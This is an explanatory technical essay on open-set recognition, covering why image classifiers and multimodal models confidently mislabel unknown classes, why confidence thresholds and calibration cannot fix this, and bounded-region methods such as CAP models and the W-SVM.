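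Experiments also tested predictions of the hypothesis. If a network detects novelty only through missing features, a partly hidden known object should look novel. Heavily blurring the known objects, an extreme form of hiding, lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54, where chance is 0.5. Training on additional classes should improve novelty detection by producing more informative features. On CIFAR-100, adding 80 classes to ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, although the novelty score ignored the additional classes' logits. Even with the additional classes, novel images activated fewer features than known ones.

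Dietterich and Guyer compare the networks to kittens that grew up surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal lines in a 1970 experiment. The kittens later ignored a rod held in the direction they had never seen.

The hypothesis also predicts where detection will fail. If a picture shows a deer (a known class) and a lynx (an unknown one), the deer activates all its usual features, so the top logit is high and the network does not detect the lynx. Detection also fails if the unknown object itself has familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes new classes for known ones that they closely resemble. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, add that measuring distances to class centres does not solve this problem, because the unknown inputs lie within or near the dense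 regions of the known classes. They also measured uncertainty by adding random noise to a network's weights, but the scores for known and unknown inputs overlapped wherever the classes did.

### Fooling images

An input can activate familiar features without resembling any object. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced such inputs by artificial evolution. Their algorithm keeps the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the network on the result. If the new image scores higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaces that image. One version changes individual pixels, while the other changes a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns.

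On MNIST, fewer than 50 generations produced images that people could not recognise as digits but the network classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. A network trained on ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool by changing individual pixels. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59 per cent, although images for 45 classes reached 99 per cent or more. For images made of regular patterns, the median reached 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to the median for natural photographs.

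The evolved images only needed features that set a class apart from the other known classes. The image for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many of the images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the networks learned parts and textures more than the overall structure of objects. Some images also fooled a second network with a different architecture.

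Retraining did not solve the problem on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added the images to the training data as an extra "fooling" class, and the new network learned to recognise them. But the same program then evolved new images that fooled the new network, even after many rounds of retraining. Each round turned one set of images into known unknowns but left others to be found. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), which introduced OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, found that a threshold on the softmax probability improved open-set recognition somewhat but did not solve the problem of fooling images.

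Fooling images also show why calling an input "far from the data" requires specifying the space in which distance is measured. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, which the ImageNet network reduces to 1,000 logits, so a vast number of different images must share nearly the same logits. A pattern of red stitches can be far from every photograph of a baseball in pixel space but close to such photographs in the space of the network's last features. Images can also be close in pixel space but far apart in feature space. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research in which an imperceptible change to a photograph of a lion made a network label it "library".

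The ReLU theorem concerns distance in input space, whereas the familiarity hypothesis concerns the learned features. In Dietterich and Guyer's plots, novel images lay between the known clusters rather than beyond them, so limiting how far each class extends outwards would not have been enough to exclude them.

### Vision-language models still choose from a list

Huge image collections from the internet probably include most everyday objects, so few of these are unknown unknowns, in the strict sense, to models trained on them. A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and text into vectors in a shared space. To classify a photograph, the user supplies a list of class names, and the program returns the name whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) points out that this list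 brings back the closed-set assumption. If the list contains only fox, deer and badger, a lynx still gets one of those names, however many lynxes were in the training data.

They gave six such classifiers each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names and once with the correct name removed, so that every remaining name was wrong. With a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct answers, only 46 to 58 per cent of the accepted answers were right. Accepting every answer would have given 38 to 44 per cent, depending on the model. A threshold strict enough for 95 per cent of accepted answers to be right kept less than 12 per cent of the correct ones. This is a severe test, because ImageNet includes many similar breeds of dog, so removing one name often leaves a close substitute. Half the inputs were also unknown, and a larger share of the accepted answers would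 be right if unknown inputs were rarer.

Miller and colleagues also tried adding decoy names to the list, so that unknown objects would match those instead. With 2,500 random strings of letters, the model ImageBind gave a real but wrong name in 22,872 cases, down from 50,000. But its accuracy with the full list fell from 76.8 to 68.4 per cent, because some photographs of known classes matched the decoys. For some models, the decoys mainly caught errors that already had low confidence. Adding more real class names made the classifiers worse both at naming known classes and at rejecting unknown ones, so a list of every noun in the dictionary is unlikely to work.

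### Multimodal models when the right answer is missing

Multimodal language models can take images as input and reply in words, so they can answer "none of these". They still use a softmax, but it is computed over pieces of text, which can be combined into any reply, instead of over the known classes. If such a model still picks a wrong label, the cause must be what it has learned rather than the lack of an output for unknown inputs.

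In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put all 1,000 ImageNet class names in the prompt and found that multimodal models sometimes replied with a name that was not on the list. With only four options, this did not happen in practice. Earlier evaluations counted such replies as errors, while Kisel and colleagues replace them with the closest name on the list. That is sensible for measuring closed-set accuracy, but it removes a possible sign that the right class is missing. Of the 31,250 images they relabelled, 4.3 per cent showed none of the 1,000 classes.

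Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested rejection directly in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They gave 27 models 22,831 questions about images, each with "None of the above" as the last of five options. That option was correct for about one question in seven. Gemini-2.5-Pro chose it in 52.4 per cent of those cases, the best result among the large proprietary models, and GPT-5 did so in 38.4 per cent. The small open model Cambrian reached 65.3 per cent, but it also chose "None of the above" for 28.6 per cent of the questions that had a correct option. Five people answered a sample of the questions and chose "None of the above" in 67.5 per cent of the cases where it was correct, compared with at most 52.5 per cent for the models on the same sample, although each person had only eight such cases.

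Larger models improved more at recognition than at rejection. A newer Qwen model with 235 billion parameters scored 83.0 per cent on questions with a correct option, up from 79.0 per cent for an older one with 7 billion, but its rate of correct rejection rose only from 32.3 to 34.6 per cent. A prompt that urged caution made 20 open models choose "None of the above" more often, both when that answer was right and when it was wrong. Tong and colleagues found no improvement in the models' ability to tell the two cases apart, so the prompt had mostly shifted the threshold for rejection. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, the models still picked a specific answer to nearly half of the questions.

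*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) removed the right answer from multiple-choice questions about videos. When the prompt simply told the models to choose from the remaining options, they pointed out the problem in at most 2.4 per cent of cases, which may partly be because they were following the instruction. But even when "None of the above" was an option, most models chose it less than a third of the time, and they were about as confident as they had been on the original questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on multiple-choice tasks may have taught the models to pick an option even when none is right. Giving the models more frames from each video made them better at answering the original questions but worse at noticing that the answer was missing.

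Reasoning through the options one by one raised the rate at which the model Qwen3-VL correctly chose "None of the above" from 17.4 to 48.2 per cent, while its accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0 to 63.9 per cent. When the prompt did not mention that all the options might be wrong, the model still detected this in only 4.4 per cent of cases.

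## Why thresholding confidence is an ill-posed fix

A simple fix for a classifier that always names a known class is to have it return "unknown" when its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues write this as a two-step rule. The program finds the most probable known class, then returns that class if its probability is at least a threshold δ and "unknown" otherwise. The rule requires no retraining and works with almost any classifier that outputs probabilities.

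Confidence thresholding is much older than open-set recognition. In 1970 C. K. Chow proved that a threshold on the largest class probability is the best way to decide which inputs to reject, but the proof relies on conditions that don't hold once unknown classes can appear.

### Chow's rule

Chow studied classifiers with a reject option, which can decline to label an input and leave it to a person or a slower procedure. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the model as one of costs, in which the goal is to minimise the expected loss from errors and rejections together. Suppose a correct label costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and a rejection costs c. Naming class k for an input x then has an expected cost of 1 − p(k | x), so the best class to name is the most probable one. Rejecting x costs c regardless of what x is. Rejection is therefore cheaper when

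maxₖ p(k | x) < 1 − c

Choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input also minimises the average loss. A threshold of 0.9 is right if c = 0.1, meaning ten rejections are as bad as one wrong label.

The proof requires a complete list of classes, because 1 − p(k | x) is the chance of error only if the probabilities cover everything that x could be. Complete lists were the normal setting at the time. For example, Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, start from an observation that comes from one of m possible classes with given prior probabilities. The proof also requires the true probabilities. If a network outputs 0.95 when the true probability is 0.80, a threshold of 0.9 accepts an input that it should reject.

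A small example satisfies both conditions. Inputs have a single feature x. Class A follows a normal distribution centred at −1 and class B one centred at +1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. Bayes' theorem gives p(B | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), so the confidence is 1/(1 + exp(−2|x|)), which reaches 0.9 at a distance of 1.1 from zero. A threshold of 0.9 rejects everything between −1.1 and 1.1, which is 52 per cent of the known inputs. It gives 46 per cent the right label and 1.8 per cent the wrong one, compared with 15.9 per cent wrong without rejection. At c = 0.1, the rule cuts the average loss from 0.159 to 0.070.

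Now suppose an input from some third class arrives at x = 10. The classifier labels it B with a confidence of 0.999999998.

The case against using Chow's rule on unknown classes is as follows, though there are objections to every step. Confidence compares the known classes only with each other, so an input that fits none of them can still get high confidence for one. Using Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that an input is unknown requires the share and density of unknown inputs, which the training data do not contain. The training data therefore determine neither the right threshold nor the error rate of any given threshold.

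### Uncertain is not the same as unknown

A classifier can be unsure which known class an input belongs to, and it can also be unsure whether the input belongs to any of them. In the example, these two kinds of uncertainty are almost inversely related.

| x | Density of known inputs | Confidence | Answer at threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.242 | 0.50 | "unknown" |
| 1 | 0.226 | 0.88 | "unknown" |
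| 2 | 0.123 | 0.98 | B |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.9997 | B |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.999999998 | B |

Known inputs are densest at 0, where confidence is lowest. Thresholding labels even an input at the exact centre of class B "unknown". As x moves beyond 1, inputs become rarer but confidence keeps rising. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* describes thresholding as a way to reject uncertain predictions, not unknown classes. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) make the same distinction in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*.

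Real networks may not behave like two bell curves, and their scores may carry some information about novelty as well as about doubtful labels. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested this with 21 detection scores on 56 networks that shared an architecture but were trained differently. If the scores reflected only doubtful labels, they could not separate unknown inputs from misclassified known ones. Misclassified inputs did lower performance, but the scores still separated many of them from unknowns, and the paper concludes that the scores are "more than mere failure detectors". Misclassified inputs made almost no difference to NNGuide and GRAM, two scores that use the network's features, so the evidence is better for those scores than for plain confidence.

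Confidence scores can also fail to separate known from unknown inputs when a network is trained on partly wrong labels. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most of these networks' mistakes on known classes had low confidence (93.2 per cent in the pooled results), and that their scores overlapped with those of unknown inputs. A detector that uses such a score cannot reliably distinguish a difficult image of a known class, such as a fox, from an image of an unknown class, such as a lynx.

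### Fitting no class and still favouring one

The point x = 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of B and eleven from the centre of A. It is practically impossible under either class, but it is about 485 million times more likely under B than under A, and confidence depends only on this ratio.

x = 10 is arguably an extreme case, since most novel images in Dietterich and Guyer's plots lay between the known clusters. If we imitate those images by drawing unknowns from a bell curve centred at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold of 0.9 rejects 97 per cent of them. It rejects none of the unknowns around 10, so whether the fix works depends on where the unknown inputs fall.

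Chen and colleagues studied unknowns that fall close to a known class. They trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, using photographs of 100 bird species, and tested it on those species and 100 others. A confidence threshold accepted 16 per cent of all the unknown birds, but 44 per cent of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. With aircraft, the same type of threshold rejected 47.5 per cent of the known images and accepted 87 per cent of the unknown images with a confidence of at least 0.9.

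The measure is partly circular when the score is confidence itself, since any threshold of 0.9 or lower would accept every high-confidence unknown by definition. But it still shows that a user can lose 47.5 per cent of known images to a threshold that lets confident errors through. Better features did not remove the problem. Replacing an older network, ResNet-50, with DINOv2 raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10 to 50 per cent, but it also raised the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted from 48 to 87 per cent.

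### What Bayes' theorem needs

If π is again the share of unknown inputs, u(x) their density and k(x) the density of known inputs, Bayes' theorem gives

p(unknown | x) = π·u(x) / (π·u(x) + (1 − π)·k(x))

In the example, knowing k(x) exactly is not enough to tell whether an input is unknown. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are unknown. With the same training data, an input at 10 is almost certainly unknown if the unknowns are spread evenly between −100 and 100, but almost certainly known if they follow the narrow bell curve around 0. In the second case, even class B produces inputs at 10 far more often than the unknowns do.

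Jain and colleagues conclude from this that Chow's proof of optimality does not carry over to open-set recognition. They also conclude that a classifier can only estimate class probabilities up to an unknown constant, because the normalising sum in Bayes' theorem runs over all classes, including the unknown ones. They concede that this constant could be very large or very small, even in their own method.

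We could instead reject inputs where k(x), the density of known inputs, is low, since k(x) can be estimated from known data alone. This would reject x = 10. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that k(x) doesn't measure the probability that an input is unknown, which depends on the ratio u(x)/k(x). *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also gives this ratio as the best detection score.

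Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with known inputs from a bell curve centred at 0 and unknown inputs from one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model centred at 0 describes the known inputs perfectly, and its density separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it describe the known inputs very badly but raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the score now falls steadily from left to right and the unknown inputs happen to lie to the right. A better density model can therefore be a worse detector, although the accurate model is still a decent detector in this example.

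*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) shows how much it can help to have information about the unknowns. The benchmark contains 655 photographs from the ImageNet collection that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. Combinations of eight networks with 21 detection scores, and eight vision-language models, all accepted at least 51 per cent of these photographs at a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of the known ones. But a vision-language model given the names of the unknown classes as negative examples accepted only 6.0 per cent. Its features could separate the two groups once it had the right names to compare them with. However, if a user has those names in advance, the classes are no longer unknown unknowns.

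### The right threshold and its error rate

The next table applies four thresholds to the two bell curves and to both groups of unknowns, each with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Threshold | Known inputs rejected | Unknowns around 0 rejected | Unknowns around 10 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 10% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 27% | 73% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 52% | 97% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 90% | over 99.9% | 0% |

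The known data determine the second column but not the other two. No threshold can improve the last column without rejecting practically every known input. Confidence depends only on the distance from zero, so a threshold that rejects an input at 10 also rejects everything closer to zero. With the same classifier and the same known inputs, the AUROC of confidence is about 0.81 for the unknowns around 0 and zero for those around 10.

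The best threshold depends on what share of inputs are unknown, as well as on where the unknowns lie. Suppose they lie around 0 and all errors count equally, including false rejections. If half of all inputs are unknown, a threshold of 0.84 minimizes errors. If a fifth are unknown, the best threshold is 0.66, and if only a tenth are, it is best to reject nothing. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* (2021) makes the related point that the right threshold depends on how similar the known and unknown classes are, which varies with the combination of classes.

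Engineers often avoid the question by choosing the threshold that accepts a fixed share of known inputs, usually 95 per cent. This threshold is well defined and can be set from known data alone, but it controls only false rejections. In the example it is 0.55, at which the classifier accepts 84 per cent of the unknowns around 0 and all of those around 10. The engineer could not learn either figure from the training data.

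Measures that average over all possible thresholds, such as the AUROC, do not help an engineer choose which threshold to use. *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* criticises the AUROC for this reason.

### Thresholded machines on MNIST and LETTER

Jain and colleagues tested the fix on two datasets that researchers considered solved, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the printed letters of LETTER. One-vs-rest SVMs trained on all ten digits were about 98 per cent accurate. The team then trained on six digits and added the other four to the test one at a time. For LETTER, they trained on 15 letters and added up to 11. They repeated each test 20 times with randomly chosen classes.

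The SVMs used an RBF kernel and were tuned by cross-validation on the training data. Some versions always named a known class, while others converted their scores to probabilities and answered "unknown" below a threshold. Accuracy on MNIST dropped significantly as soon as some digits were left out of training, even with the threshold. On both collections, the F-measures of all the existing methods declined as the number of unknown classes grew. Part of this decline is unavoidable for an SVM that never answers "unknown". If four of ten equally common digits are unknown and it names 98 per cent of the known ones correctly, it is right on 59 per cent of the test digits.

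Jain and colleagues set the threshold in these tests to half the test's openness, or 0.067 for six training digits and ten test digits. If a method's probabilities sum to 1 over the six known digits, its confidence is always at least 1/6, so this threshold rejects nothing. It could only affect methods that estimate each class's probability separately. The formula also uses the number of unknown classes in the test, which a real user would not know. The experiment therefore shows that accuracy falls when unknown classes are added, even for methods with good closed-set accuracy, but it is weak evidence about what a carefully chosen threshold could achieve.

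Jain and colleagues' PI-SVM applied the same threshold to a different score and kept a high F-measure as the number of unknown classes grew. It fits a probability curve to the scores of a single class's positive examples, without using the negatives for this fit.

### Why calibration on known data does not help

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the labels it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Many deep networks are too confident even on known classes. Calibrating them can correct this, but would not necessarily make thresholds work on unknown classes.

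Platt scaling, the usual way to get probabilities from an SVM, fits an S-shaped curve that converts a score into the probability of the positive class. It fits the curve using only scores from known positives and known negatives. Jain and colleagues object that this builds the closed-set assumption into the probabilities, because an input that resembles none of the known negatives need not be a positive. The curve also approaches 1 as the score grows, so an unknown input with a high enough score gets a probability close to 1.

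Even perfect calibration on known inputs would not remove the difficulty. In the example of the two bell curves, the classifier already reports the true probabilities for A and B. If a fifth of all inputs are unknowns around 10, the labels it gives at the threshold of 0.9 have an average confidence of 97.5 per cent, but only 63 per cent of them are right.

Recalibrating a two-class classifier also cannot change which inputs are accepted once the threshold is adjusted to match, as long as the correction preserves the order of the confidences. If it turns 0.9 into 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 accepts the same inputs that a threshold of 0.9 accepted before. With more classes, temperature scaling can change the order somewhat because it acts on all the logits at once.

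Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi (2022), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration for Open-Set Recognition*, measured the effect of temperature scaling. They trained networks on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, chosen at random, and tested them on all ten with a threshold on confidence. They did the same with the house-number images in SVHN. They chose the temperature using held-out images of known classes. The table gives a ResNet's expected calibration error, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

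| Test | Before scaling | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all classes known | 0.069 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10, four classes unknown | 0.346 | 0.230 |
| SVHN, all classes known | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| SVHN, four classes unknown | 0.220 | 0.204 |

Scaling nearly removed the calibration error on CIFAR-10 when every class was known. With unknown classes, it removed about a third of the error on CIFAR-10 and less than a tenth on SVHN. Two other architectures gave similar results. Replacing softmax with OpenMax lowered the error on CIFAR-10 after scaling only slightly, to 0.197, which left the model far from calibrated.

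### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues extend the argument from confidence to nearly every detection score computed from a classifier trained only on known classes. They argue that such scores are misspecified because the user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, and the scores measure something else. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. Scores based on features measure how far the input lies from the training data in the network's feature space.

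Their experiments show that logit-based scores can fail on both known and unknown images. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so the networks' predictions are rightly uncertain. Confidence and similar scores separated these photographs from photographs of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, received almost the same scores as known images. Across 14 networks and several sets of unknown images, logit-based scores accepted on average more than 60 per cent of the unknowns at a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the known inputs.

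One of their tests is less relevant to open-set recognition. A language model was trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It then accepted over 95 per cent of the inputs from SNLI, a second dataset that uses the same three labels. By the definition of open-set recognition, those inputs belong to known classes, so accepting them is correct.

Feature-based scores have a different weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so the feature vectors of the two animals overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the class means relative to the spread of the data, had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

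They also consider the most common proposals for improving detection:

- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself.** Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate how much the limited training data leave open about the right model. This uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, though unknown classes do not disappear. In an experiment with three known classes, detection got worse as the training set grew.
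- **Adding an "other" class.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.
- **Training for uncertainty on outliers.** This improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but cut accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10 per cent.
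- **Using larger networks and more data.** Detection improved, but slowly. Even a classifier trained on both known and unknown examples, using the features of the largest network, still had an error of more than 5 per cent on the hardest set.

The two bell curves support the first of these points. Even when both curves are known exactly, so that no uncertainty about the model remains, the input at 10 gets a confidence of nearly 1. With limited data, however, a Bayesian classifier can be less confident far from its training examples, so the method may be useful in small problems even if it converges to the wrong target with unlimited data.

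Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to the position of Li and colleagues by warning that a poor result can come from a contaminated benchmark, and needs checking before anyone takes it as a sign that the task is impossible. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance, on memos, which were meant to be the unknown class. However, the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them too. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911.

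Part of the gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the contamination was removed. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier with access to the labels of the unknown inputs separated them from the known ones with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known data closed the gap. Balachandran considers the two findings complementary.

Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for methods that estimate how likely each input is to be out of distribution. By their own formula, this estimate requires u(x), which is the missing information. A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if the unknowns that turn up in practice happen to get low scores. How often they do has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the claim that the score is misspecified. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) notes the converse,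 that a score can detect unknown inputs well and still be a harmful measure of uncertainty.

### Every open-set method ends in a threshold

Using a threshold cannot in itself be the mistake, because any yes-or-no decision based on a single number compares that number with a cutoff. Critics of thresholds use them too. The PI-SVM labels inputs below a minimum probability as unknown. Chen and colleagues object to asking whether a score is high enough, but their method, EGUR-A, accepts an input when a combined risk is at most τ. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* keeps a threshold on uncertainty alongside OpenMax, because an unknown shark may produce nearly the same pattern of activations as a known one, only weaker. Even if the distribution of the unknowns were known, the best rule would compare a score with a constant.

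The choice of score makes a large difference in the example. Suppose the classifier ignores confidence and rejects inputs that are more than 2.5 away from both class centres, so that it accepts everything between −3.5 and 3.5. It then rejects all the unknowns around 10 and only 0.6 per cent of the known inputs, but it accepts practically all the unknowns around 0, most of which the confidence threshold caught. Applying both tests would reject both groups of unknowns, but also more than half of the known inputs. A third group of unknowns, centred at 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, would still pass both tests 96 per cent of the time.

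EGUR-A also combines scores. It checks whether the input is close to the training examples of the proposed class, whether it is closer to them than to those of other classes, and whether its feature vector fits the overall pattern of the known data. When Chen and colleagues adjusted all methods to reject the same share of known images, EGUR-A accepted the fewest high-confidence unknowns on all three image collections. In the aircraft collection, it accepted 7 per cent of these unknowns but also rejected 70 per cent of the known aircraft.

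The reply is right that the fault lies in the score, but no score is best for all unknowns. Li and colleagues improved the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average by restricting it to the feature directions that best separated the known inputs from a particular set of unknowns. However, the directions that were best for unknown ImageNet classes worsened detection of textures and of plant and animal photographs. Choosing the best score, like choosing the threshold, therefore requires information about the unknowns that isn't available.

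### The sense in which the fix is ill-posed

Chow's problem is well posed because its solution exists, is unique and is stable. Given the costs and the true probability of every possible class, the best threshold is 1 − c, which varies smoothly with c.

The open-set problem is to use examples of the known classes alone to find the threshold with the lowest expected loss on a test that includes unknown classes. This problem has no unique solution, because the same training data are compatible with unknowns around 0 or around 10, making up any share of the inputs. Depending on which is true, the best threshold could be 0.84, 0.66 or none at all. In statistical terms, the best threshold is not identifiable. More training data from A and B would not help, because the example already assumes perfect knowledge of both classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* likewise says that a threshold on its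 own outlier score is difficult to set because it "depends on the unknown unknowns".

The existence of a solution is less of a problem, because if somebody specified the unknowns completely, some policy would always have the lowest loss, even if it rejected nothing. Only certain requirements have no solution. For example, no confidence threshold can reject most of the unknowns around 10 while accepting half of the known inputs.

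The detector is also uncertain because it is fitted to a finite sample of known data. A different sample could change the verdict on an input near the threshold. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* studies how this uncertainty affects 11 detection scores. Unlike the ambiguity about the unknown classes, this kind of error shrinks as the sample grows.

An ill-posed fix is different from an ill-defined task. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined" because some researchers want to find new classes and others want to find any input on which the classifier will fail. Open-set recognition clearly defines the right answer for each input, but the training data alone do not determine which threshold will produce the most right answers. Choosing that threshold also requires an assumption about the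 unknown inputs.

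## Classifiers that accept only a bounded region

Confidence can stay high at any distance from the training data, so a confidence threshold does not limit how far the accepted region extends. A score that must fall with distance avoids this problem. *Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) introduces a general model based on this idea, called compact abating probability (CAP). "Abating" means the probability of class membership decreases as an input moves away from the known data. "Compact" is the mathematical term for a closed and bounded region.

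### Why a threshold on a CAP score bounds the region

The formal condition, as *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* restates it, is a ceiling on the score. Let A(x) be the score of an input x for some class. The score is abating if, for every x, the class has a training example x* such that

0 < A(x) ≤ Ψ(d(x, x*))

Here d is the distance between the two points. The ceiling Ψ is a continuous, non-negative function that decreases with distance, and the integral of its square is finite. A threshold on such a score bounds the accepted region. The proof takes four steps.

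1. The ceiling must approach zero. If it stayed above some positive number c at every distance, its square would stay above c² and the integral would be infinite.
2. For any positive threshold δ, there is therefore a distance R beyond which the ceiling is below δ.
3. An input farther than R from every training example of the class is also farther than R from x*. Its score is below δ, so the classifier rejects it.
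4. Everything the classifier accepts therefore lies within R of a training example. With n examples, the accepted region fits inside n balls of radius R, so it is bounded.

A stricter threshold gives a smaller R. Open space excludes a small ball of radius r around each training example, so a threshold above Ψ(r) keeps the accepted region inside those balls and makes the open-space risk zero.

The two training deer are at 6 and 9 on a line, and the score is exp(−d²), where d is the distance to the nearest one. With a threshold of 0.1, the classifier accepts inputs within R = 1.52 of a training deer, which covers 4.48 to 10.52. It rejects the input at 1,000 that the linear SVM labelled "deer". With a threshold of 0.5, R shrinks to 0.83, and the classifier also rejects a new deer at 7.5, halfway between the two training deer.

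Bendale and Boult extended the result to combinations of scores. If a weighted sum of m CAP scores, with weights between 0 and 1, is at least δ, then at least one of the scores must be δ/m or more, so the accepted region lies inside a union of m bounded regions. A product of scores also has a bounded accepted region if at least one factor is a CAP score and no factor exceeds 1, because the product is then never larger than its smallest factor.

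### Older methods that already qualify

Several older methods already accept only a bounded region. For example, a threshold on a fitted Gaussian density does so because the density falls towards zero in every direction.

A one-class SVM with an RBF kernel is also a CAP model. Its score is a sum of kernel values with positive weights, minus a positive constant. Far from the data, the kernel values approach zero and the score becomes negative, whereas a two-class SVM's score can stay positive there if its bias is positive. Mendes Júnior and colleagues note that, for this reason, systems with a one-class SVM for each class have a bounded accepted region. The nearest non-outlier algorithm, which draws a ball around each class mean, is another CAP model.

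Bendale and Boult compared this algorithm with a softmax over the distances to the class means. Far from all the means, the softmax gives the nearest one a probability close to 1, so its confidence does not fall as inputs move away from the known classes. On ImageNet classes, the softmax performed about as badly with a threshold as without one, and clearly worse than the balls. In their largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, the balls improved accuracy by almost 74 per cent over plain nearest-mean classification. Much of that gain was to be expected, because the plain classifier never labels an input "unknown".

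Deep networks are harder to fit into this framework. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* proves only a weaker property for a network with sigmoid outputs, which convert each logit separately into a number between 0 and 1. Within each region where a ReLU network is linear, the output decreases in the direction in which the logit falls fastest. Moving an input at right angles to that direction doesn't change its score. If the region is unbounded in that perpendicular direction, so is the part of it that the classifier accepts.

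### Extreme value theory

The CAP condition requires the score to fall but does not specify where the boundary should be, which depends on the least typical members of a class. A thousand photographs of ordinary deer give little information about how odd a deer can look, and a curve that fits the thousand well overall may fit the few oddest badly.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett theorem, concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution. Rudd and colleagues compare this to the central limit theorem, by which sums of many random numbers approach a bell curve. In both cases, one can know the shape of the limit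 without knowing the original distribution.

For the smallest of many values that cannot go below some limit, the usual choice is the Weibull distribution:

F(z) = 1 − exp(−((z − τ)/λ)^κ) for z above τ

The location τ is where the distribution starts, the scale λ sets its width, and the shape κ sets how sharply it rises. F(z) is the probability of a value no larger than z.

The theorem supports this choice but does not fully justify it. A bound on the values rules out the Fréchet family, but some bounded distributions still lead to a Gumbel limit. The theorem also describes the single most extreme value over many samples, whereas open-set methods fit the curve to the several most extreme values of one sample. A related result, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, covers values beyond a high threshold.

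A threshold on a fitted Weibull curve F(z) limits the distance from known data if z is that distance. But if z is an SVM score, the threshold limits only the score, which can stay positive at any distance, so fitting the curve is not enough to bound the accepted region.

### The W-SVM: a one-class gate and two calibrated scores

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* also introduced the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM), which combines a one-class SVM with a two-class SVM for each known class. Geng and colleagues describe how it labels an input.

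The system rules out any class to which the one-class SVM assigns a probability of 0.001 or less. For each remaining class, the two-class SVM, trained on that class against all the others, computes a score. A fitted Weibull curve converts the score into the probability that the input belongs to the class, and a fitted reversed Weibull curve converts it into the probability that the input does not belong to the known negatives. The system multiplies the two probabilities and picks the class with the highest product, but answers "unknown" if that product is below a second threshold. The developers recommend setting this threshold to half the openness of the problem.

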